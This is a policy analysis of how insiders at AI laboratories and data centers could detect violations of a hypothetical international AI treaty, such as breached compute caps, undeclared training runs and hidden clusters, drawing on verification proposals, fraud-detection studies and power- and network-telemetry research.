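# Which violations of an AI treaty could insiders at laboratories and data centers observe?

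## What an AI agreement would restrict, and why insiders matter to checking it

No treaty limiting the training of AI models is in force. By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of incidents, and six American technology executives had signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. Binding limits exist only in researchers' drafts. As in arms control, each party to such a limit would want assurance that the others are complying, but would also have reasons to limit what foreign inspectors see. One source of assurance is insiders, meaning anyone whose job exposes them to the restricted activity, from researchers who train models to contractors who repair the cooling. What insiders could notice depends first on what an agreement would forbid.

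### How far the talks have come

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The two governments did announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American and Chinese passages on AI, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), say much the same, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Neither passage mentions a limit on training or any form of inspection. Trump told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, on sharing with China, that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The second remark bears more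 directly on verification, because inspection requires a country to give outsiders access to its AI work.

The US and China had promised another exchange by November. Beforehand, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a dialogue in which the two governments would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the 27th as the date of the next round. It remains unconfirmed whether that round took place and what resulted.

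Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. On his return, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding. Without a written rule, an insider has nothing to compare events with. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

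On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight that companies training frontier models, the most capable of their day, are to set up: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. None of these layers caps the size of a training run. The accord has no legal force, and the outside auditor would report to a committee of the company's own board, not to another government.

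### Compute and how to count it

Most proposals for a binding agreement start from compute, the calculations that computer chips perform. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A training run produces or improves a model by adjusting its parameters on many chips, often over weeks or months, and its size is the total number of FLOP it uses. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Training and inference can use the same chips, so an observer cannot tell which is happening just from seeing that the machines are busy.

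A cluster is a group of networked chips that can work on one job. Because clusters contain different makes of chip, analysts measure their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip that can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. No real job reaches that speed, and the fraction of it that a job reaches is called its utilization.

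A worked example shows how these quantities fit together. Suppose an agreement sets a compute cap of 10^26 FLOP per training run, and a company uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for a run of 3×10^26 FLOP. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the cluster performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^19 FLOP per second.

The whole run then takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days, and passes the cap on day 29. For the remaining 58 days, everyone who keeps the cluster running is helping to violate the agreement, though nothing in the machine hall changes when the run passes the cap.

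### What a draft agreement contains

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has published the full text of a possible treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that states lack the political will for the treaty and offer it as an end goal they could approach in stages. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, and each would keep independent means of checking the other's compliance.

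The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, so the draft would have prohibited training either one. They justify the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and that better algorithms and data keep raising what a given amount of compute can produce.

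To make the thresholds enforceable, the coalition would locate existing chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. It would forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, in one place outside such a facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips inside, and would initially have to distinguish inference on existing models from the training of new ones. Undeclared chips are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues propose looking for them with supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power-consumption monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

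How many people a violation involves depends heavily on where the threshold is set. At the same 40% utilization, the cluster of 100,000 chips would cross the draft's upper limit in about seven hours, within a single shift. A thousand chips would need 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could hold unmonitored, would need about five years to reach the upper limit but only 18 days to pass 10^22 FLOP, the point at which approval becomes compulsory. The person using those 16 chips to pass 10^22 FLOP without approval might be the only witness.

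Compute limits do not stop models from improving through better algorithms, so the draft also restricts research. It would prohibit work that advances toward superintelligence and work that would undermine the verification methods, such as research into training that needs no large cluster. A large training run draws power and occupies thousands of chips, whereas an idea for a better algorithm may leave only notes, code and a few small experiments as evidence. The research rules therefore depend most on people, and Scher and colleagues name interviews and whistleblowers as the means of checking them.

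### Five ways to cheat

Such an agreement would need an inspectorate (an international or joint body that checks compliance) and would require parties or companies to declare their chips, sites, training runs and test results. Five kinds of violation follow from those duties. The examples in the table are invented.

| Violation | What makes it a violation | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Breached compute cap | A run or cluster exceeds the permitted size | A company declares a run of 9×10^25 FLOP under a cap of 10^26 and lets it continue to 3×10^26 |
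| Undeclared training run | A known cluster carries out training that the operator should have declared | An operator reports that 20,000 chips at a registered site are answering users' questions; for six weeks they train a new model |
| Hidden cluster | Nobody has declared the cluster's existence or location | A firm installs 5,000 chips in a building listed as a logistics warehouse |
| Concealed capability result | A developer withholds what a test showed about a model's abilities | A late test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen; the inspectorate receives only an earlier, weaker result |
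| Falsified declaration | A statement to the inspectorate is untrue | A company that owns 100,000 chips declares 60,000 |

These overlap, which matters when deciding which employee could notice what. A fully declared run at a registered site can still breach a cap. The company may have filed an honest estimate and broken the rule only by continuing the run, in which case the evidence is in the running total of compute, not the original paperwork. An undeclared run, in turn, may stay under every cap. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run of 5×10^23 FLOP is lawful only with approval, and an engineer watching the job would see the same thing whether or not it had been approved.

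A hidden cluster violates the agreement even before anyone trains a model on it, so its builders and suppliers may be able to notice it long before any AI researcher arrives. Concealing a capability result is also a violation, even if the site, chips and training run all comply, because what the inspectorate was told differs from what the evaluators found.

Falsified declarations can accompany any of the other four violations. An operator who reports training as inference, for example, has run an undeclared job and filed a false statement about it. But a company can also file a false declaration without committing any other violation, for instance by understating its stock of chips to keep some in reserve that it never misuses. The person who could expose this may work in accounts and not know what the chips are for.

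### Declared and undeclared uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, divides verification along a similar line. To check declared uses of compute, the inspectorate has to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models, data and code have the required properties, including their evaluation results. To establish that there are no undeclared uses, it has to account for all the work done at known data centers and satisfy itself that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

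Four of the five violations fit this scheme easily. A declared run that exceeds its cap fails the check on how a model was made, and a concealed capability result fails the check on evaluations. An undeclared run shows up, if at all, as unexplained work at a known site, and the last check is meant to find hidden clusters. Falsified declarations don't belong to any one check because every check on declared uses is meant to detect them.

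Checking a declared training run is easier than finding a hidden cluster. For a declared run, inspectors have a claim to test, a place to go and a list of people to question. They have none of these for a hidden cluster, so someone must first tell them where it is.

Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips for several months. The 87-day run in the worked example is well within that scope, but a seven-hour breach of the threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, or a forbidden cluster of 20 chips, is outside it. We would need further argument to be confident that the methods described below work for rules that strict.

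### Six layers, three of them human

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could confirm compliance by itself if fully built. Security features inside the chips would log their activity. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors would record measurements such as power use. Analysts could then compare the data and measurements with the declared work. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews of personnel and national intelligence activities.

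The case for the personnel-based layers is partly that they could be ready sooner. According to Baker and colleagues, these layers could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, while cheats could probably circumvent the technical layers until research on them has made substantial progress. They rate whistleblower programs as simple, backed by precedent and ready to implement, but do not claim to know how well such programs would work.

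The three human layers require different things of the insider. A whistleblower has to recognize a violation to report it, which is demanding because it requires knowing both what happened and what the rules or declarations allowed. An interviewee can reveal a violation without recognizing it. For example, if a technician truthfully describes replacing network cables in a hall that the operator has declared empty, the interviewer can compare that account with the declaration. Interviews can also expose people who lie, through inconsistencies between their accounts, though Baker and colleagues note that this depends on how well accomplices can lie undetected.

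Intelligence sources may be recruited agents who pass on documents, or people who do not know that an agency is reading their messages. Analysts elsewhere work out what the material means. A state can gather intelligence without the other side's cooperation, which makes it especially useful for detecting hidden clusters. But third parties find it hard to check. A government that accuses a rival based on an intercepted message may be unable to show the message to the inspectorate without losing the source.

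All three layers draw on the size of the AI workforce. A large violation takes many people, and a secret becomes harder to keep as more people share it. Baker and colleagues attach a caveat to whistleblower programs in particular: their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A simple model shows how strongly. If *n* people know of a violation and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

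1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1%, ten people give a chance of about 10%, fifty people about 39%, and five hundred more than 99%. If the five hundred are more loyal and *p* is only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 39%. Assuming independence also overstates the chance. A state that selects its staff for loyalty, or threatens their families, lowers everyone's *p* at once, so adding more people under the same pressure helps much less than the formula implies.

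For a whistleblower program, *n* in this calculation is the number of employees who know enough to recognize the violation. A data center may employ five hundred people, of whom only ten know enough. If each of those ten has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about one in ten.

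## How to work out who would witness a violation

An inspectorate can find the employees who know enough to recognize a violation by starting from the violation and working toward the jobs, since an organization chart does not show who these employees are. It lists the acts the violation requires, the trace each act leaves, and the jobs that bring people into contact with each trace, then applies four tests to each job. It needs to do this before it interviews anyone, because it cannot talk to everyone. Baker and colleagues note that the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider AWS have around 100,000 employees each, and suggest that the inspectorate hold confidential meetings mainly with the most relevant staff.

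### From the violation to the jobs

Suppose a company declares a run of 9×10^25 FLOP under a cap of 10^26 and lets it continue to 3×10^26. Someone has to decide to go on. Engineers have to leave the job running past its planned end and restart it after faults. Data-center staff have to power, cool and repair the chips for another two months. The company has to pay for the electricity and give up other uses of the chips. Whoever deals with the inspectorate has to file a false total or file nothing.

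Most of these acts leave traces. The decision leaves messages and perhaps minutes. The training software logs its progress, which gives engineers a running total or the figures to work one out. Repairs leave tickets, and electricity use leaves meter readings and invoices. A false filing leaves a copy, but a failure to file leaves no record, so a person would notice it only if they knew both what the log contains and what the company has told the inspectorate. Different departments may handle the two.

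Cheats also take extra steps to hide the violation. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their employers, found no attempt at concealment in only 11%. The most common method, used in 39% of cases, was to create false paper documents. Concealment creates new witnesses. If a company shows inspectors an altered log, whoever altered it is a witness, and engineers who remember the original figures could contradict it.

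Starting from the acts involved in a violation, instead of from job titles, also identifies witnesses who take no part in it. For example, a researcher on another project who was promised chips for week five and is still waiting in week nine has evidence that the training run using them has lasted longer than planned.

### The reference case in numbers

In the reference case calculated earlier, the company's run on 100,000 H100-equivalents passes the cap on about day 29 and finishes on about day 87, assuming 40% utilization.

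*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses 40% as an illustrative figure for utilization during training. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly achieve around 50%, and at that rate the run would pass the cap on day 23 and finish on day 69. After 26 days, the total would be about 9×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, just under the cap, and about 1.1×10^26 at 50%, just over it. A witness who knows only how many chips are running and for how long therefore couldn't tell whether the company had passed the cap. They would need to know the utilization as well, or read the total from the log.

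The run's power demand is easier for outsiders to see. A data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, according to Scher and Thiergart, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scaled up to 100,000 chips, that is about 120 MW, and over the whole run

120 MW × 2,083 hours ≈ 250 GWh.

The company has used about 83 GWh of the 250 GWh when it passes the cap. But an employee who pays the electricity bill cannot infer a violation from the other 167 GWh, because the bill would be much the same if the declared run had ended on day 26 and the chips had switched to a different, permitted job.

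All this assumes a single site. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could spread a large run over many smaller data centers at an acceptable cost, for example by splitting 100,000 chips among 20 sites. Each site would then have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW. There would be twenty maintenance crews instead of one, but each would see only a twentieth of the run. In 87 days, the chips at one site would reach 1.5×10^25 FLOP, far below the cap. Only the people coordinating the sites could see the whole run.

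### Four tests for each job

Once the inspectorate has a list of jobs and traces, it asks four questions about each job.

- **Access.** Does the person come across the trace in the ordinary course of work? A log that an employee could open only by asking a colleague for permission does not count.
- **Understanding.** Can the person tell what the trace means, for example that a busy cluster is training a model and how far the run has gone?
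- **Baseline.** Does the person know what the company declared or what the agreement allowed?
- **Evidence.** Does the person have something an inspector could check, such as a document, a date, a serial number or the location of a log?

A person who passes all four tests can make a report, meaning a claim that somebody broke a rule, together with the means of checking it. Expertise and knowledge of the rules cannot make up for a lack of access. An engineer who knows the cap but has never seen the log can only suspect a violation.

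If a witness fails one of the other tests, their report is usually still useful as a clue, because the inspectorate may be able to supply what is missing. A person who lacks the baseline won't come forward, since nothing they have seen looks wrong to them, but the inspectorate holds the declarations and can still learn of a violation by interviewing them. If a witness doesn't understand a trace, the inspectorate can employ specialists to interpret it, provided the witness remembers enough detail. A specialist may be able to use "we replaced 40 network cables in hall C in the second week of March", but not "the machines were busy".

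Someone who lacks only evidence recognizes the violation and may well report it, but the company can deny everything. The inspectorate can use the allegation to decide where to look, but if the company has wiped the logs by the time inspectors arrive, the investigation may go no further.

A witness can also fall short in several ways at once. A cleaner who has noticed that one hall is hot, but has no idea why or since when, lacks understanding, a baseline and evidence. The inspectorate would learn nothing useful from the cleaner unless it already suspected that hall.

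The table below applies the tests to the reference case. The entries are inferences about a company that doesn't limit access to its logs to the team running the job. Tighter compartmentalization, which divides work so that each person knows only their own part, would change some answers to "no".

| Job | Access | Understanding | Baseline | Evidence | What the inspectorate could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
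| Executive who approves the extension | Yes | Yes | Yes | Messages, minutes | A report |
| Engineer running the training job | Yes | Yes | Only if told what the company declared | Training log | A report, or a clue if the engineer assumes the company declared the full run |
| Technician replacing failed parts | To repair work and its dates | That the chips are busy, not what they are doing | No | Repair tickets | A clue |
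| Clerk paying the electricity bill | To the invoices | No | No | Invoices | A weak clue |
| Compliance officer who files the declaration | Not to the log | Perhaps | Yes | Copy of the declaration | Nothing it does not already hold |

The engineer is the most important of these witnesses, and their usefulness depends on the baseline test, meaning whether they know what the company declared and was allowed to do. The cap itself would presumably be public, but companies might treat their declarations as confidential, and an agreement could allow exceptions. An engineer who sees the run's total pass 10^26 may therefore reasonably suppose that somebody obtained approval. The compliance officer knows exactly what the company declared but can't see the run, so a report would need information from both of them.

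### A published list of likely witnesses

Baker and colleagues list employees who would have information about three classes of violation. Two groups appear throughout the list. "Officials" deliberate on, order or coordinate the violation. They range from senior executives and top advisory bodies to lower-level managers, both in government and in companies that collude with it. "Spoofers" defeat any technical monitoring.

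| Class of violation | Employees who would have information |
|---|---|
| Non-compliant declarations of large-scale AI development or deployment | Researchers and engineers who contribute to the declared activity, and so could notice false claims about where a model or its outputs came from, false evaluation results, or computing jobs designed to deceive the monitoring; officials; spoofers |
| Undeclared large-scale uses of known clusters | Researchers and engineers who contribute to the undeclared activity, or to a permitted activity that someone has altered to hide it; officials; spoofers; staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
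| Undeclared large-scale compute | Researchers and engineers, as for undeclared uses; officials; spoofers, here including people who divert chips or break locks meant to stop non-compliant use; construction and operations staff, such as maintenance workers and guards; suppliers' staff who provide chips, energy and other equipment; people who design and set up the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff |

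Breached caps and concealed capability results count here as non-compliant declarations, while falsified declarations can fall into any of the three classes. For example, a company that reports only 60,000 of its 100,000 chips has filed a false declaration, but the people best placed to know about the other 40,000 are the staff who bought and installed them, and those staff are listed only under undeclared compute.

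Undeclared compute has the longest list of occupations, because a secret data center requires builders, suppliers and guards, while a false statement about an existing one does not. Hidden clusters are not necessarily the easiest violation to detect, though, because many of these extra witnesses would fail the tests of understanding and baseline. An electrician wiring a hall may not know that the racks are for AI chips, and would have no reason to know whether the owner had declared the building.

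The list roughly identifies who would have access to information. Its main limitation is that it doesn't show whether those people would understand the information or could compare it with a declaration. Baker and colleagues recognize this problem. They observe that employees may know things inconsistent with a declaration without being aware of any violation, and they suggest letting employees check the relevant declarations in interviews.

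The list is also incomplete, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge when they say it covers "some employees". It omits data-center staff from the class of non-compliant declarations, although in the reference case they would service the chips for 58 days after the run passed the cap. Finance staff appear only under undeclared compute, but an undeclared run at a known site could also show up in their records, for instance if the company refunded customers after cancelling their use of the chips. An inspectorate would identify both groups if it started with the acts involved in a violation and then worked out what traces they would leave.

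Spoofers, who deceive monitoring equipment, would be the smallest group and possibly the easiest to locate. Spoofing at the hardware level would probably take specialists in hardware security. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, with perhaps a handful of groups doing very good work on attacks. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious researchers. Baker and colleagues conclude that an inspectorate might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and offer each a chance to report. Tampering with a chip's design would involve more people. An interviewee with manufacturing experience said that changing an existing design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail, so many people at the manufacturer would know about it.

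### How many people work on a model

To show how many people could report a large violation, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three prominent models or model families.

| Model or family | Core contributors | All named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

These figures describe models released in 2023 and 2024 and are no guide to the size of a team in 2026, especially as Baker and colleagues expect that automation could reduce the number of people needed. We also can't compare the rows with confidence, because each developer decided for itself whom to call a contributor.

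The table's counts leave out many possible witnesses, who would matter more than the people counted if the violation were a hidden cluster. The counts probably exclude construction and maintenance workers, suppliers' staff and some of the developers' own employees, such as those who work on products. The GPT-4 figures also exclude staff at Microsoft, whose cloud division OpenAI thanked for designing and managing the infrastructure.

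Contributor counts probably far overstate how many people would witness a breach of a compute cap. Contributors to a model include people who prepare data, build evaluations or write safety policies, and many of them would never see the run's total compute. In the simple model used earlier, if each witness has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with GPT-4's 287 contributors, 57% with its 85 core contributors, and about 11% if only a dozen people knew both the total and the declared figure. The four tests are meant to identify the people who know both figures. The number of names on a paper is at best an upper limit on how many of the developer's model-building staff could be among them.

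### Which roles expose corporate fraud

Nobody has yet broken an AI treaty, so evidence about which workers would notice a violation has to come from elsewhere. Corporate fraud is a reasonable source because it also takes place inside organizations, leaves records, and is noticed by people doing their ordinary work.

ACFE collected its cases from fraud examiners who had investigated them between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method, at 15%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Multiplying these shares shows that employees' tips uncovered about 24% of all the frauds, customers' about 9% and vendors' about 5%. The vendors' share is modest, but it supports including suppliers among the possible witnesses, as Baker and colleagues do for undeclared compute.

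In the study, a typical fraud had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, while the run in the reference case would be over in less than three. A tip that arrived after a year could still expose the breach, but by then the company would have had the model for nine months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. The company's leaders would almost certainly have approved a breach on the scale of the reference case.

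The median duration of a fraud was 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or three or more. This is weak evidence against the idea that large conspiracies leak sooner, because accomplices who share the proceeds differ from employees who only know the secret, and a result for groups of "three or more" may not hold for groups of three hundred. Still, an inspectorate should not assume that every additional participant makes a secret come out sooner, since participants can also help to keep it.

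The frauds ACFE studied differ from a treaty violation in that the employer is the victim. ACFE defines occupational fraud as enriching oneself by misusing the employer's resources. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, who would normally want the fraud to stop. If the company itself ordered a treaty violation, the supervisor may be carrying out the order.

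The cases in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) come closer, since most concern companies accused of deceiving their investors. The paper covers 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. The three economists read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that a company's own management or board did not disclose, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, 7%.

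Dyck and colleagues explain part of this pattern by how hard it is for each group to discover a fraud. Employees learn about it through their work, while a lawyer or a financial regulator has to search for it. Access to inside information raised the probability that a group would be the one to expose a fraud by 15 percentage points, although the effect disappeared when the researchers gave larger frauds more weight.

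But access was far from sufficient. Dyck and colleagues argue that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, yet employees exposed only about 17% of cases. In health care, where employees who reveal fraud against the government can claim part of the money recovered, they exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care workers were unlikely to be three times as observant, so the 17% figure probably understates how often employees were in a position to know. What employees could see seems to have mattered too. They were less likely to expose fraud in industries whose companies have more layers of management, which fits the idea that people far below the executives see less of what they do. A compartmentalized AI project would deliberately increase that distance.

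The data cannot show who witnesses frauds that never come to light. The classification is also disputable. In the Enron case, Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower, because they wanted to identify whoever first set events in motion. They add that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists they credited, in which case the share of frauds credited to employees is too low.

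### How far a state-backed breach resembles fraud

Corporate fraud and violations of an AI treaty are most alike in how insiders learn of them. An accounts clerk at a fraudulent company and a technician at a data center both handle records that someone else would rather they did not think about. Both kinds of wrongdoing also need routine work from people who do not know about the plan.

We should expect fewer employees to recognize a treaty violation than a fraud, even if just as many encounter its traces. An employee who finds an invoice for goods that never arrived can tell that something is wrong without seeing a confidential document. But a training run of 3×10^26 FLOP looks like ordinary work, and an employee would have to compare it with the treaty's limit and a declaration to know that it was a violation.

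There would also be fewer outsiders to detect a violation. Short sellers, journalists and industry regulators together exposed about 40% of the externally detected cases in the sample of Dyck and colleagues. But a government that backs a breach controls the regulators and may control the press, and a secret state cluster has no shares to sell short. It may also have no paying customers, who were the second-largest source of tips in ACFE's study.

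A state can also screen and watch its staff more closely than a company can. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims, but they describe AI developers under domestic regulation as more law-abiding and more likely to have whistleblowers than the states an international agreement would have to check.

For these reasons, the fraud studies are more useful for choosing whom to ask than for predicting how often anyone will answer. They support looking beyond the core team to suppliers and support staff, but they do not establish a probability of detection. ACFE's 43% is the share of known frauds that came to light through tips. An inspectorate could use it to estimate how likely a tip is only if the denominator also included the frauds that no one discovered.

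## Undeclared training runs and breached compute caps: what data-center engineers can see

Even at a registered site, inspectors have to find out what the chips have been doing. The company may say that they are answering users' questions when they are really training a model. Many engineers could detect this, because a large training run affects a site's power, network and storage in ways that other work mostly does not. The company may also say that a training run will stay below the compute cap. Few engineers could contradict that, because they would need a running total of the compute used.

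### The power signature of training

Each chip in a training run computes on its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results and update the model before any can begin the next step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect on power demand, using data from production clusters. A chip draws close to its rated maximum while it computes and can fall close to its idle level during the exchange. Since tens of thousands of chips do this at once, demand at a single site can swing by tens of megawatts. In the paper's data, the swings ranged in frequency from once every five seconds to three times a second.

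Power demand also falls when the run saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a fault. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), the drop is steep, demand shoots back up tens of seconds later, and inference does not create similar patterns.

An electrician at the site would easily notice how sharply the power demand of AI chips changes. Bizo (2025), in *Electrical considerations with large AI compute*, estimates that in the worst case the demand of a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can jump from 60 or 70 kW to more than 150 kW. Ordinary servers also have sudden changes in demand, but at different times, so their total demand stays fairly steady.

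There is less published evidence about inference, but it mostly supports Uptime Institute. In one recording in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power measurements, two chips answering a steady stream of requests stayed near their power limit with only a few brief dips, though a whole site may behave differently. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, point out that some inference may have a rhythm like that of training, for example when servers do nothing but read long prompts or work through a large batch of test questions. A technician who sees the rhythm therefore has good reason to suspect training but can't be sure.

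The operator may also have smoothed out the power swings for ordinary reasons. Large swings can damage generators and transmission equipment, so utilities limit them. Choukse and colleagues describe three remedies: running pointless calculations during the quiet phases, setting a minimum power level on the chips, and putting batteries in the racks. NVIDIA presents its version of the minimum power level as a way to reduce strain on the grid. Installing such equipment gives an engineer no reason to think the company is hiding anything.

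But smoothing also leaves traces. On the chips that Choukse and colleagues tested, the minimum power draw could be set no higher than 90% of rated power, and brief peaks reached 110%, so demand could still vary by a fifth of rated power. A battery can flatten demand completely at the building's meter, but Kimpson and colleagues note that it must then charge and discharge in time with the training. The technician who maintains the battery would see those swings. At a site that the company has declared as inference only, the purchase of smoothing equipment is also a weak sign of training, since inference needs it less.

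### How accurately measurements identify training

Several research groups have tested whether software can recognize training from physical measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, but few site employees would attach such a probe.

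*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses measurements much closer to what staff already have. The researchers collected telemetry, or automatic measurements from equipment, once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 test runs on nine types of chip, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest of the jobs they had disguised.

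Ordinary monitoring software stores many of the same readings. A site engineer could export a week of them for an inspector to check, even if the engineer could not interpret them. But the inspector would need to know that the readings were genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that prevents the operator from tampering with the counters, and existing monitoring systems may not have it. Their software also mistook about 3% of other work for training, so it would wrongly flag about thirty of every thousand lawful inference jobs.

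Building staff would look for signs of training in the power entering the whole site. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center and searched its power demand for a rhythm of roughly one cycle per second, allowing for gradual changes in speed. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. No one has yet repeated the test with a meter at a real training site, and the simulated inference workloads follow the researchers' own model, which they have not checked against measurements.

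A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining the results over time. They also tested eight ways of hiding training, and only varying the amount of work in each training step defeated their method often. The most effective version escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, but in small experiments it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. If that held at the scale of the reference case, the run would take 168 days instead of 87, and engineers on every shift would have almost twice as long to notice it.

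The simulated meter took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Many people who handle power data see less detailed data. Choukse and colleagues report that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, which averages out a one-second swing. A power technician would therefore be a good witness at a site with fast meters or troublesome equipment, but a poor one where the only records are 15-minute totals.

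### What each team has on its screens

Building technicians can tell from meters, breaker alarms and temperature readings which halls are busy, since when, and roughly how many megawatts the chips draw. Cooling staff learn less than electricians because temperatures change too slowly to show power swings that last a second or two. High power draw alone doesn't mean that a hall is training a model, since steady inference can also keep chips near their power limit. Neither group normally needs to know the job's name or owner.

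Hardware repair staff receive alerts that identify a machine, a part and a type of fault. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, lists typical faults from a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips: memory errors, failed links between chips, and chips that stop responding to their server. The alert gives the repairer a date and location that an inspector could check later.

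Network engineers can see much more of how a job is structured. NVIDIA's guide to monitoring AI clusters recommends tracking network traffic, error rates and congestion. Scher and Thiergart explain that in training, groups of chips working on different batches of data must share what they have learned from each batch, while in inference they need no such connection. An engineer who finds thousands of network ports sending bursts in the same rhythm can conclude that one job spans all of them, and can count the ports to estimate its size. Scher and Thiergart caution that advances in distributed training may make network traffic an unreliable way to tell training from inference.

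Network engineers can see more of a training job when they have to trace a fault. NVIDIA describes a job that, three days in, slowed down for six hours because one network link had begun to make more errors. Nothing had failed outright, but every chip had to wait for the slowest one. To find such a fault, the team has to compare readings from the chips, the network and the scheduler (the software that assigns machines to jobs). While doing this, an engineer could easily learn how long the job had been running and how many machines it used.

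Storage engineers can see checkpoints being saved. Lablup analyzed 523 checkpoint events on its cluster over 55 days, or between nine and ten a day. Data was written at an average of about 40 gigabytes per second during bursts of saving, and read at about 150 gigabytes per second when reloading after a restart. A service that answers users' questions also has to load its model, but it doesn't need to save a new copy every few hours. The file dates show when training began and whether it is still going, and an expert can roughly estimate the model's size from the file sizes.

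Cluster operators, who run the scheduler, have the best view of a job's size, length and owner. Under NVIDIA's guide, they monitor running jobs, reservations and waiting times, and the scheduler also has to record who submitted each job and which machines it occupies. Operators can therefore calculate a job's chip-hours without understanding the model. But the owner may be listed only as an account number or a project's code name, and a job name like "serving-test-4" may not show what the job actually does.

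Companies with many sites may also have staff who monitor all of them at once. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, for instance, displays an owner's chips by location, with their power, temperature, errors and utilization. If a company split the reference run among 20 sites, someone with this display could still see all 100,000 chips. They would need a scheduler record or similar evidence to show that the 20 groups were working on one model, because the service doesn't record what the chips compute.

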